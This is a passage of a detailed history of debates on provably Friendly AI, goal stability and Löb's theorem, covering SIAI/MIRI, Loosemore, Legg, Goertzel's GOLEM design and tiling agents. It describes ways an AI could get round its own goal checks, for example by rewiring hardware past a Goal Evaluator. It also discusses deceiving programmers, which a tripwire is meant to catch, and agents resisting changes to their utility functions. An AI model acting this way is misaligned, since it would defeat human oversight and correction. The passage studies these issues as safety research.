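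He illustrated this with a set of training examples in which three human smiles are labelled "plus" and various dogs, cats, boats and a car are labelled "minus". The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of these examples. When the AI becomes a superintelligence and encounters smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories for the first time, the two rules give different answers. More computing power does not help, because nothing in the new objects shows which rule the programmers meant.

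Hibbard answered Yudkowsky that people widely agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He thought it inconsistent to imagine an AI clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky had already argued that rewarding agreement had the same problem as the earlier design, since tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

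Hibbard was right that a very capable AI could predict how people would classify a smiley face. But his design also needed the AI to care about that classification, which the ability to predict it does not guarantee. He still had to specify what would count as a person agreeing. Yudkowsky had shown that a learning system could settle on the wrong rule, not that it usually would. Hibbard asked him for a general demonstration, or at least a stronger example, and got neither. But the possibility alone was serious for anyone who wanted a proof, because a proof that the AI keeps its rule is just as valid when the rule is wrong.

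### What the 2006 chapter promised

Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, as did Richard Loosemore and Shane Legg in the same period. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he called the plan for a provable invariant interesting but complained that SIAI had published no details. He also objected that, by Gödel's theorem, any consistent system strong enough for the proof leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem does imply this, but the statement SIAI needed may not be one of them. He added the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human, which most logicians reject. A proof about a program also doesn't confine the program to the logic of the proof. The seL4 kernel, for example, has been formally verified and runs software of every kind.

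The draft chapter that had annoyed Hibbard was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks in 2008. In it Yudkowsky (2006) answered a similar objection based on Rice's theorem. Nobody can predict whether an arbitrary system performs multiplication, he wrote, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. Likewise, bridge builders only have to show that their own bridge will carry 30 tons, and they can leave a margin for safety. This argument leaves open whether anyone can understand a powerful AI as well as a bridge or a chip.

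He then turned to the objection that an AI able to rewrite its code could remove any constraint. As in 2001, he replied that being able to change one's goals is not a motive to change them, and he gave the example of a pill that would make him enjoy murder, which he would refuse to take. This time he also asked what would happen if the AI made a mistake while modifying itself, and he proposed formal proof as the solution.

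Yudkowsky's model was the way engineers verify computer chips. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a complex program fills in the formal proof between them, and a simple program checks every line. People contribute insight but make errors in long arguments, while theorem provers are reliable but have too many possible steps to search. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine both abilities, inventing large changes to its own design and verifying them with extreme reliability, so that it might "remain knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of changes. He slightly overstated how much engineers proved, because chip makers mostly proved critical parts correct, such as the arithmetic units, and tested the rest. But engineers did divide the work as he described, and the seL4 team worked in roughly the same way.

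In the chapter, Yudkowsky promised stable goals but did not claim that a proof would show the goals to be good. He distinguished technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work as its builders think, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. A proof of stability would prevent only some technical failures and no philosophical ones. Yudkowsky counted the smiley faces as a technical failure because the programmers wrongly predict what their code will do, even though the computer runs it as written.

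He offered the proof as one way to keep an AI's goals stable, and said the chapter would not explore the idea in detail. He referred readers to Schmidhuber's paper for "a related notion".

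## Objections on the lists and forums, 2005 to 2013

Although SIAI had published few details of its plan for a provable invariant, critics argued about it on SL4, on their own blogs and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started. Some thought the proof Yudkowsky wanted was impossible. Others thought somebody might find it, but only after a less careful project had already built the AI.

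### Loosemore and complex systems

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to the word "proof". "Proofs are for mathematicians", he wrote on the SL4 mailing list in October 2005, in a message that Wilson quoted in his reply. Loosemore compared asking for a proof about a mind's behaviour to asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf.

Loosemore's argument came from the study of complex systems. He had begun putting it to Yudkowsky that September in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), and he set it out at length in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). A complex system in his sense has many simple parts that exchange messages and adapt to one another. Most such systems behave chaotically or freeze, but some show orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's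 Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Small shapes called gliders move across the grid, and larger ones called glider guns produce gliders endlessly. Loosemore believed that no formula could derive a list of all such shapes from the game's rules.

Loosemore thought AI designers ignored this problem when they chose a mechanism for the parts, such as a rule for revising probabilities, and assumed that the whole system would reason the same way. He expected this assumption to fail once the AI had to form its own concepts from experience, because that kind of learning needs the adaptive parts that make a system complex. He concluded that Yudkowsky's approach could not succeed in "absolutely guaranteeing" a Friendly AI, though he left room for weaker evidence of friendliness. He admitted that he couldn't be certain a working AI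 would be complex, and claimed only "overwhelming indications" that it would be.

In the September debate, Wilson had answered that designers did not need to predict an AI's thoughts or actions, only to show that its goals would stay within certain bounds. He did not mind how complex the rest became. When Loosemore brought up the tree, Wilson replied that an AI suited to formal verification would be more like software than an organism. Its designers would restrict how its components could interact, so that if each component reasoned correctly, the whole system would too.

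The Game of Life supports Wilson's general point that people can prove a limit on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so no pattern can affect a cell a hundred squares away in fewer than a hundred turns. But this limit is easy to prove because it follows directly from the rule for a single cell. If an AI's goal is spread across millions of adapting parts, it does not appear in the rule for any single part. Wilson's answer therefore requires a design in which the goal has a definite place in the code.

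Wilson did not have such a design. He thought a verifiable AI was probably possible with unlimited computing power, but he wrote that the critical question was whether one could run on a real machine. At first his requirements had seemed to rule out every powerful technique he knew, including genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own structure. He had since come to believe that good substitutes existed, but offered this only as a personal opinion. He also accepted that people might build an AI by the messy route, given enough computing power or luck. Today's most capable AI systems were built in roughly that way. They are large neural networks, which get their abilities from training rather than from components designed to be verifiable. Loosemore did not show that a verifiable AI is impossible, but his picture of AI fits these networks much better than Wilson's.

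Loosemore wanted to replace proof with experiment. He proposed software that would let a researcher build a hundred different cognitive systems in a week, give them all the same data and compare the results. He also wanted to put different motives into small systems, let them meet in simple virtual worlds, and watch how they cooperated and reacted to threats. Wilson called this "ridiculously unsafe" and thought designing an AI's motives by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. He also doubted that anyone could invent a hundred really different designs in a week.

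Later the same day Loosemore dismissed the theory of Friendly AI as "armchair speculation". Wilson conceded that nobody had a finished theory, but said that such theories take years of preliminary work. Loosemore had also challenged Wilson to say when he had last built a complete AI and tested its stability. Wilson replied that no one had ever built one, which was as much a problem for Loosemore's method as for his own.

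### Legg's unprovability argument

In 2006 Shane Legg, a doctoral student who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, sketched an argument on his blog that no one could prove a powerful AI to be friendly. He reasoned that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would have to include a proof that it is powerful, and that results like Gödel's rule this out. The argument fails because, even if nobody can prove that an AI is powerful, someone might still prove that it is safe if it is powerful, or that it has some safety property whether or not it is powerful.

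Legg did prove a theorem about the first half of the argument, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem concerns predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and memory it uses. Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

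No predictor can learn every sequence. Given any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it adds only a few instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be about n bits long or longer.

Such a predictor can be called n-strong. Legg showed that n-strong predictors exist for every n, but that for any given formal system there is a value of n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is n-strong. If a system that proves only true statements did contain such a proof, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found one, then output the predictor the proof is about. The program would need to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, which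 takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down. For large n, the program would be much shorter than n bits, but no program that short can generate an n-strong predictor, so the proof cannot exist. Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1000.

The difficulty comes from an extremely demanding standard, under which an n-strong predictor has to learn even sequences that would take an astronomical time to compute. It does not come from the predictors' size, since a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the seL4 kernel. Legg also proved that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose first k symbols take fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> steps to compute, at least once k is large enough. An AI could therefore be very capable in practice without being 1000-strong. The theorem is also about ability, not safety, and someone who proves that an AI keeps its goals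 does not have to prove that it predicts well.

Legg also drew a more modest conclusion. Because powerful predictors have to be complex and complex programs are hard to analyse, he concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour". This is a forecast about research, not a theorem, but it has held up better than the blog argument because most progress in AI since then has come from experiment.

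### The halting problem and finite machines

The halting problem came up repeatedly on SL4. In October 2009 a subscriber, John Clark, argued that because of it, a mind with a fixed goal must sooner or later get stuck in an endless calculation. He thought people escape this because they can get bored and change their aims. Robin Lee Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that a mind can keep its main goal and still give up on a method that isn't working. A timer that interrupts a calculation serves the same purpose as boredom. Powell added that a mind that kept repeating a useless step would be showing stupidity rather than commitment to a fixed goal.

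Powell was right on this point. A program with a timer can stop a calculation without determining whether it would ever have finished. It will sometimes stop too early and miss an answer, but it will not get stuck.

Turing's theorem depends on unlimited memory, so it does not support Clark's further argument that limits on a computer with infinite memory must also apply to a real one. Powell described a proof, from a published paper, that halting can be decided when memory is finite. A machine that has N possible states, counting both processor and memory, and receives no outside input must either stop or repeat a state within N steps. Each state determines the next, so a machine that repeats a state will loop forever. Tracking the states therefore shows whether the machine halts. The same method would decide any other question about the machine's output, so Rice's theorem does not apply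 to it either.

N is enormous, because a memory of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. Even 300 bits, less than 38 bytes, have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The paper described its method as having no practical use. Powell disagreed, because he planned to apply it to one small piece of a program at a time. He imagined a function that uses a few mebibytes of memory and put the number of states at "terabytes or less", few enough to list on a large disk drive. But he had squared the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that power. For one mebibyte, which is 8,388,608 bits, squaring gives about 70 trillion, while the true number of states has about 2.5 million digits.

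Powell's suggestion to divide programs into parts was still a good one, and verification engineers do the same. But they reason about all the states together, as the range checker did, rather than listing them, and they also need a specification for each part. Powell would have tested the higher-level parts with stand-ins for the lower-level ones, which is informative only if the stand-ins behave like the real parts.

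His theorem also applies only to machines that receive no outside input, and an AI that deals with the world receives input constantly. It can return to an earlier state and behave differently the second time because its input is different. Clark's argument that proof is impossible in principle therefore fails because real computers are finite, but their finiteness is almost no help in writing a proof.

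### Goertzel's steadfast design

In March 2010 Goertzel, by then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at SIAI, tried to design an AI whose goals would provably survive self-improvement. He called such an AI "steadfast" in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel, 2010). He expected steadfastness to be fairly easy to prove if the designers kept a few parts of the AI fixed and let it rewrite the rest.

When Goertzel described the idea to a Chinese friend, she remarked that such an AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. In his design the parent is the Goal Evaluator, a separate program that scores every possible future. A Searcher looks for new programs to run the AI, and a Predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to each future. A fixed Metaprogram combines these estimates with the scores and installs the program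 with the best expected result. The Metaprogram also looks for better Searchers and Predictors. A fixed Tester checks each new Predictor by calculating how well it would have predicted the AI's recorded past.

One of the AI's goals is to preserve this arrangement. If a new program would disable the Goal Evaluator, the futures it leads to should get low scores, and the Metaprogram should reject it. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the AI would keep the arrangement while pursuing its goals, if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and "no one messes with the underlying hardware".

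The hardware condition is harder to meet than it looks, because "no one" has to include the AI. An AI that can act in the world may become able to rewire its own machine. The main safeguard would be the Predictor's forecast that rewiring leads to a low score, but a Predictor that has always been right about the past may be wrong about an ability the AI has never had. The Tester would not detect this error, because it can check predictions only against past data.

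Goertzel got partway through a proof. Nine days later, after renaming the design GOLEM, he wrote that he had some theorems about it but they were "pretty weak". He did not publish a proof with the design.

On another mailing list, Abram Demski asked whether the Goal Evaluator could really be a simple program, as Goertzel had proposed. If it were an AI that improved over time, it would need its own evaluator, which Goertzel called the Chinese Grandparent, and the series would have to end somewhere. Goertzel adopted a solution based on Demski's suggestions, in which a basic evaluator remains the standard and the Searcher finds faster programs that approximate it.

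Mike Tintner raised a similar objection to Clark's. He thought that an AI unable to undergo a major conversion, such as from religion to atheism, would not be generally intelligent. Goertzel replied that a person whose only aim was to do what a god on a mountain wanted could still be extremely creative in doing it.

Goertzel came to think that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not the really hard problem. As the world changes, the Goal Evaluator would have to update the details of the goal while keeping the spirit of the original. He did not know how to define that spirit, which he called "very subjective". Yudkowsky had reached a similar view in 2004.

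### Friendliness and the physical world

Goertzel also asked how useful a proof of stable goals would be. Yudkowsky had told him in a comment that the proof would cover only what happens inside the processor. An AI with such a proof would be "internally Friendly", in Goertzel's terms, but might not be "physically Friendly", meaning actually good for people. He imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000, so that building even an AI with perfect goals would be a catastrophe. A proof of physical friendliness would have to assume that there are no such aliens, and would also depend on current physics. He pointed out that people could have used the physics of the 1800s to prove that nuclear weapons were impossible.

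In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt made a general case against provable friendliness. They wrote that a proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers had long failed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal model of the physical world, for which science had no complete and consistent theory.

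The critics were right about the mathematics, as the difficulty with Löb's theorem shows. Their point about physics is weaker, because engineers don't need a final theory of physics to show that a bridge will hold. But a bridge engineer knows roughly what the bridge will have to withstand. Nobody could know this for a superintelligence, which might act in ways that its designers' model does not cover.

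Defining Friendliness was a harder problem. In October 2009 Matt Mahoney had estimated on SL4 how long a full definition would have to be. He took Friendliness to mean, roughly, doing what people want, so the definition would have to describe the wants and knowledge of about 10<sup>10</sup> people, each of whom knows about 10<sup>7</sup> bits that nobody else knows. That comes to 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 12,500 terabytes.

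Mahoney's opponent in the thread, a programmer called Luke, replied that people often need to specify only how to interact with an object, not every bit inside it. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition takes a similar shortcut by referring to people's minds. Mahoney said that his own short definition did this too, and called it cheating. It seems a legitimate way to shorten a definition, but the definition must then make clear whom it refers to. Mahoney pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal did not define "human", and asked about embryos, people in comas and future hybrids of humans and software. Nobody in the exchange had an answer that did not depend on cultural beliefs.

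Mahoney also doubted that people could test a system smarter than themselves, because they would not know whether its answers were right. Luke gave the example of a code that is very hard to break, although anyone can check a proposed key. Mahoney asked what would happen if the AI replied that no fast method of breaking the code existed, since the tester could not tell whether that was true. Both points apply to proofs of safety. People can check a proof that a clever AI gives them, but if the AI says that no such proof exists, they cannot check that claim without a further proof.

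Goertzel and Pitt concluded that provably Friendly AI was "not achievable", though they would have loved to be wrong. They instead proposed ways to improve the odds of a good outcome, including giving AIs a stable hierarchy of goals, teaching them ethics in stages as they developed, and keeping the early steps of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended building advanced AI sooner rather than later, before there was enough technical infrastructure for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead.

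### Imperfect safety, ready in time

Such measures would make sense only if an AI without a proof had a reasonable chance of turning out well. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published in October 2010, Goertzel complained that he had never found a clear written argument that it didn't. He had to construct one himself, and he did not find it convincing. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably improve itself very suddenly and then probably destroy humanity.

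Other critics thought that SIAI would lose the race to build AI. Hibbard had written in 2005 that it was unlikely to succeed before its well-funded rivals. Legg thought that betting everything on one highly constrained project meant almost certain failure. He suggested that SIAI act more like an investor, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed this objection on LessWrong in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They described SIAI's plan as first finding a perfect theory and then building a safe AI from it before anyone else built an unsafe one. They argued that a team willing to use imperfect methods would have a decisive lead over a team that waited for the theory, so somebody ought to work on safety measures for imperfect AIs. They would prefer a 40% chance of delivering a measure that was 40%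 safe to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying these figures gives a 16% chance of a good outcome for the imperfect strategy, against 10% for the theory.

They added that a friendliness proof might be wrong, and that any real system built from the theory would contain compromises the proof did not cover. Even a team with a proof would therefore want the other safeguards. Fox and Sotala accepted that if the first AI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after people built it, searching for a proof could be right, however unlikely it was to succeed, but nobody knew that the AI would do this. They also thought SIAI might do best to concentrate on theory, since almost no one else was working on it.

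Yudkowsky replied below the post that the critics had misdescribed his aim. He was not seeking "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept", and said his own method was not 100% safe. He wanted to avoid a separate risk of corrupting the AI's goals with each change, because over a billion changes those risks would add up to near-certain failure. He thought the 40% in the critics' calculation was really about zero, which would make the imperfect strategy worthless. He argued that people who settled for 40% would never examine their design closely enough to discover this.

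His last argument is somewhat persuasive, because a person with a low standard has less reason to look for hidden flaws. But his claim about a billion changes is too strong as he stated it, since the risk might shrink with each change. The reply also did not settle how quickly an AI would start changing itself, and Fox and Sotala's conclusion depended on that.

In the discussion that followed, somebody asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. A reader proposed many layers of security, each of which might fail. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Another reader thought that an AI far more intelligent than people would find one weakness that defeated every layer at once, in which case a second layer would add nothing. The reader who had proposed the layers replied that the other was assuming perfectly correlated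 failures without giving a reason. Neither had evidence about how such an AI would behave.

Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards of this kind as a fallback, such as a tripwire that shuts the AI down when it begins to look for ways to deceive its programmers. He thought this could save people if they then abandoned the design, but he expected them to patch the fault and carry on, which he called suicide. The tripwire would also have to survive self-modification, so the AI would need goals that made it prefer being suspended and examined to continuing once the tripwire had detected something. Yudkowsky called this "a hard open problem". Even imperfect safeguards therefore depended on goal stability, at least for an AI that could rewrite itself.

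SIAI changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the dispute over its strategy continued. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion from that October. Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, began by admitting that he often talked with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Yudkowsky had little hope that safety researchers could hand their results to an arbitrary AI project late in its development.

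## Goal stability as a mathematical problem, from 2008

Yudkowsky had argued since 2001 that a self-improving AI would try to keep its goals each time it rewrote itself. From 2008 other researchers generalised and criticised this argument, while MIRI tried to turn it into a theorem.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro extended the argument from Friendly AI to goal-directed systems in general, predicting that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's list of drives into the thesis that most capable agents would share certain intermediate aims.

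The reasoning is easy to write down. Let U be the agent's present utility function and V a proposed replacement. If the agent keeps U, it will follow the plan with the highest expected U. If it switches, it will follow the plan with the highest expected V, which cannot do better by the standard of U. So

expected U after keeping U ≥ expected U after switching to V.

The agent makes the decision while it still has U, so it normally has no reason to switch.

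The inequality can fail if others respond to the agent's goals as well as its actions. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only victims who would pay. An AI that visibly changed its goals to make paying highly undesirable might never be threatened, and so might achieve a better outcome as measured by its old goals. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

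The physicist Max Tegmark doubted that an AI would keep its goals as it became more intelligent. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that people often change their goals as they learn. He imagined an AI that tries to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but once it has a complete scientific understanding of people, it discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thought that any goal based on our present picture of the world, such as making human life meaningful, might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

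This reveals a gap in the inequality, because neither side has a value once U no longer refers to anything. The AI would need a rule for carrying its goal over to its new picture of the world, and wanting to preserve U does not provide one.

Tegmark also compared the AI's goal to the "goal" of our genes, which is to copy themselves. People understand this goal and defeat it with contraceptives, and he suggested that an AI might come to find its programmed goal just as banal. The comparison is weaker than the example of the souls because people never had the goal that they defeat. As Tegmark explained, they are loyal to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal that produced them. Contraception therefore shows how a designer might end up with an agent whose goals differ from the intended ones, which is a different failure from an agent abandoning its own goals.

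Tegmark concluded that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are certain to stay well defined as an AI learns more. He saw no reason to think that an AI pursuing such a goal would let humanity survive.

MIRI mostly set this problem aside in its work on self-modification. It assumed that someone had already written the goal as a formula, and asked whether an agent could prove that its successor would serve that goal.

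### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Consider the sentence

"If T proves φ, then φ is true."

Anyone who trusts a formal system T will accept the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. But Löb showed that T can prove this sentence only if T can already prove φ.

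The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the sentence. Adding "φ is false" to T as an axiom gives a new system, T*. Since φ is false in T*, T* proves, using the sentence, that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction, so T* is consistent. T* therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

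*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also describes a helpful use of the theorem. Two programs play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two copies of FairBot play each other, neither seems able to start such a proof, because each one's choice depends on the other's.

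Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both programs cooperate. Yudkowsky and five colleagues proved this result, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

### The Löbian obstacle

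In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an agent that builds its own successor. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which would approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an AI called A<sub>0</sub> runs a chemical plant, and its goal is that no tank ever overflows. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, meaning that no tank will overflow as a result. It is considering whether to hand over the plant to A<sub>1</sub>, which uses the same system T and follows the same rule but works faster. Handing over is itself an action, so A<sub>0</sub> has to prove that it is safe. The natural argument is:

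1. A<sub>1</sub> will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything A<sub>1</sub> does will be safe.

A<sub>0</sub> can establish the first step by examining A<sub>1</sub>'s code. The second step is the sentence from Löb's theorem, with "this action is safe" as φ. T can prove this sentence for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. So before handing over, A<sub>0</sub> would have to prove the safety of every action that A<sub>1</sub> might take, one by one.

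This would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted A<sub>0</sub> to be able to approve A<sub>1</sub> without knowing in advance what it would do. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed that people cannot reliably predict what a smarter mind will do. The natural argument would meet the requirement, but Löb's theorem blocks it. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if A<sub>1</sub> is an exact copy of A<sub>0</sub>.

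Adding to T an axiom that everything the enlarged system proves is true would not help, because by Löb's theorem that system would prove every statement. An agent using it could "prove" that flooding the plant was safe.

An agent can, however, approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T<sub>1</sub> can use the second step, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor cannot approve one of its own in the same way, because it has only T. If T<sub>2</sub> adds similar axioms about T<sub>1</sub>, a line of agents that starts with T<sub>2</sub> can make two handovers, and one that starts with T<sub>100</sub> can make a hundred. Each generation has to reason in a weaker system than its parent, until one cannot hand over. Starting with a system that contains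 all of these levels only delays the problem, because the first successor must use some particular level, perhaps the millionth, and each later successor must use a lower one.

### Partial solutions and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways around the obstacle, but wrote that the underlying puzzles were "only partially addressed". One method puts an unspecified whole number, κ, into the formal system. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its parent may conclude only that the statement is true of κ − 1. Each handover still subtracts one, but because κ has no fixed value, every generation can use the same system and code.

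In the chemical plant, the goal might be that no tank overflows for the next κ hours. Suppose A<sub>1</sub> will take over in one hour, and will then act only on proofs that no tank will overflow for κ hours. From this, A<sub>0</sub> may conclude only that no tank will overflow for κ − 1 hours after the handover. But A<sub>0</sub> supervises the first hour itself, so the two periods add up to the κ hours that its proof must cover.

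This works for goals that forbid something from happening during a period, but not for a goal such as pressing a button within κ hours, because κ might be zero, and then the agent would have to press the button at once.

Goals of the second kind also show why an agent can trust its successors too much. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014) discusses a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's agent will act only if that agent has proved that somebody will press the button. If Monday's agent may assume that such proofs are correct, it can leave the job to Tuesday's agent. Tuesday's agent leaves it to Wednesday's for the same reason, and nobody ever presses the button. But an agent that trusts its successors too little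 cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites.

Two larger problems remained almost untouched. The first was uncertainty. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so a checker can accept one even from an untrustworthy source. But a plan that looks safe on some evidence may look dangerous once another fact is added, so a source that chose which facts to present could get a bad plan approved. The second was limited computing power, because a real AI cannot compare every possible successor to find the best. Yudkowsky thought that accepting any successor that was good enough was too weak a rule, and that Schmidhuber's rule for the Gödel machine, which compares making a rewrite now with continuing to search, was not specific enough.

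Yudkowsky admitted that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess program, but anyone who cannot give it is confused about the game and has no hope of writing the program.

One reader objected that there might be, say, 10<sup>10</sup> equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant, and it might be better to wait until people could see what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it cannot do. Hutter's AIXI had helped him in this way. The reader's doubt was reasonable, since none of today's leading AI systems chooses its successor by proving theorems about it.

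### Program analysis and self-trust

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, doubted that Löb's theorem mattered much in practice. On LessWrong in 2013 he pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well despite the theorem, and that program-analysis tools routinely prove facts about programs because they can return "unsure" in the hard cases. If an AI's analysis tool returned "unsure" for a proposed change to the AI's code, the AI could try a different change.

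Steinhardt described how this might work for an AI program that stores the state of the world and uses a function to choose its next action. Before replacing that function, the AI sorts all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The arrows cover everything that can happen and some things that cannot. If no path of arrows leads to a bad group, the new function is safe, and a computer can check all the paths because the number of groups is finite. The AI would propose only functions that were easy to check. Alternatively, Steinhardt wrote, one could require every change to come with a proof that it was safe.

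Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, replied that MIRI had started with exactly this last idea, and that the Löbian obstacle had nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt thought an AI would be safe if it accepted only changes it had proved safe, because he believed that whatever the AI proved would be true. Fallenstein argued that the AI would need to reason the same way about its successor, and that Löb's theorem prevents this.

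Fallenstein also explained why checking the code in detail would not be enough. The people who build the first AI in a series cannot examine the code of the millionth, which may use design principles they would not understand. They have to rely on the induction Yudkowsky had described in 2004, in which each safe AI builds another safe one. The first AI would have to rely on it too, because it would not be much cleverer than its builders.

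Another participant imagined an AI that bakes cakes inside a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a perfectly debugged safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. The participant asked whether this module would really stop the AI from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

If an AI replaces its sorting routine with a faster one, a proof that both routines put every list in the same order shows that the new program will do whatever the old one would have done, only sooner. Steinhardt had suggested checks of this kind, which compare the new program with the old one. They avoid the Löbian obstacle because the AI doesn't have to prove that its present program is safe, only that the new one is no worse. But they are much less useful for a change meant to make the AI act differently, for example by finding plans that the old program would have missed.

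Designers could also require every version of the AI to keep the same proof checker and act only on proofs the checker accepts. A designer who believes that T proves only true statements can then conclude that every version will be safe, and no version has to prove this in T. But the AI can never replace T or the checker with something better. It also keeps the checker only because its designers required it to, not because it has worked out that the proofs are reliable. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one participant argued that an AI that uses a rule because it believes the rule works is more robust than one with the rule built in.

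Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a digital copy of himself that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes, checking each one with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with very different values or to stop because it could not be confident enough in the changes. Steinhardt thought there was probably a safe enough way of reasoning that was closer to human thought than to logic. His main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete examples, while every example he knew from his own work in AI and verification suggested that the obstacle was unimportant. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, because nobody knew how to build one.

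Fallenstein was right that self-trust is a separate problem from undecidability, and answering "unsure" does not solve it. Toy models could not show whether a real AI would need to solve it, because that depended on how people would build AI.

### Proof or statistics

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the strategy conversation of October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, summed up the dispute. Everyone agreed that an advanced AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. Yudkowsky therefore favoured trying harder to get formal proofs, while Steinhardt favoured giving up on formal guarantees and thinking in statistical terms.

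Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees when the trials were independent and all alike. If he had drawn a thousand items from a barrel under those conditions without a failure, he would trust the next one to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But tests of an AI can't give that guarantee once it becomes superintelligent, because it can then do things that it could not do in any of the tests. As in 2004, he wanted proofs only about the AI itself, such as a proof that a rewrite could be expected to improve the way the AI revises probabilities.

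Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and its working parts can detect the error. But if an error changes a tenth of its utility function, nothing in the world will reveal the error to the other nine tenths. He assigned 10% of the work on Friendly AI to getting the source of its values right, and 90% to building the rest of the AI so that those values kept working as it improved itself. In 2004 he had thought that choosing the goal was the harder part.

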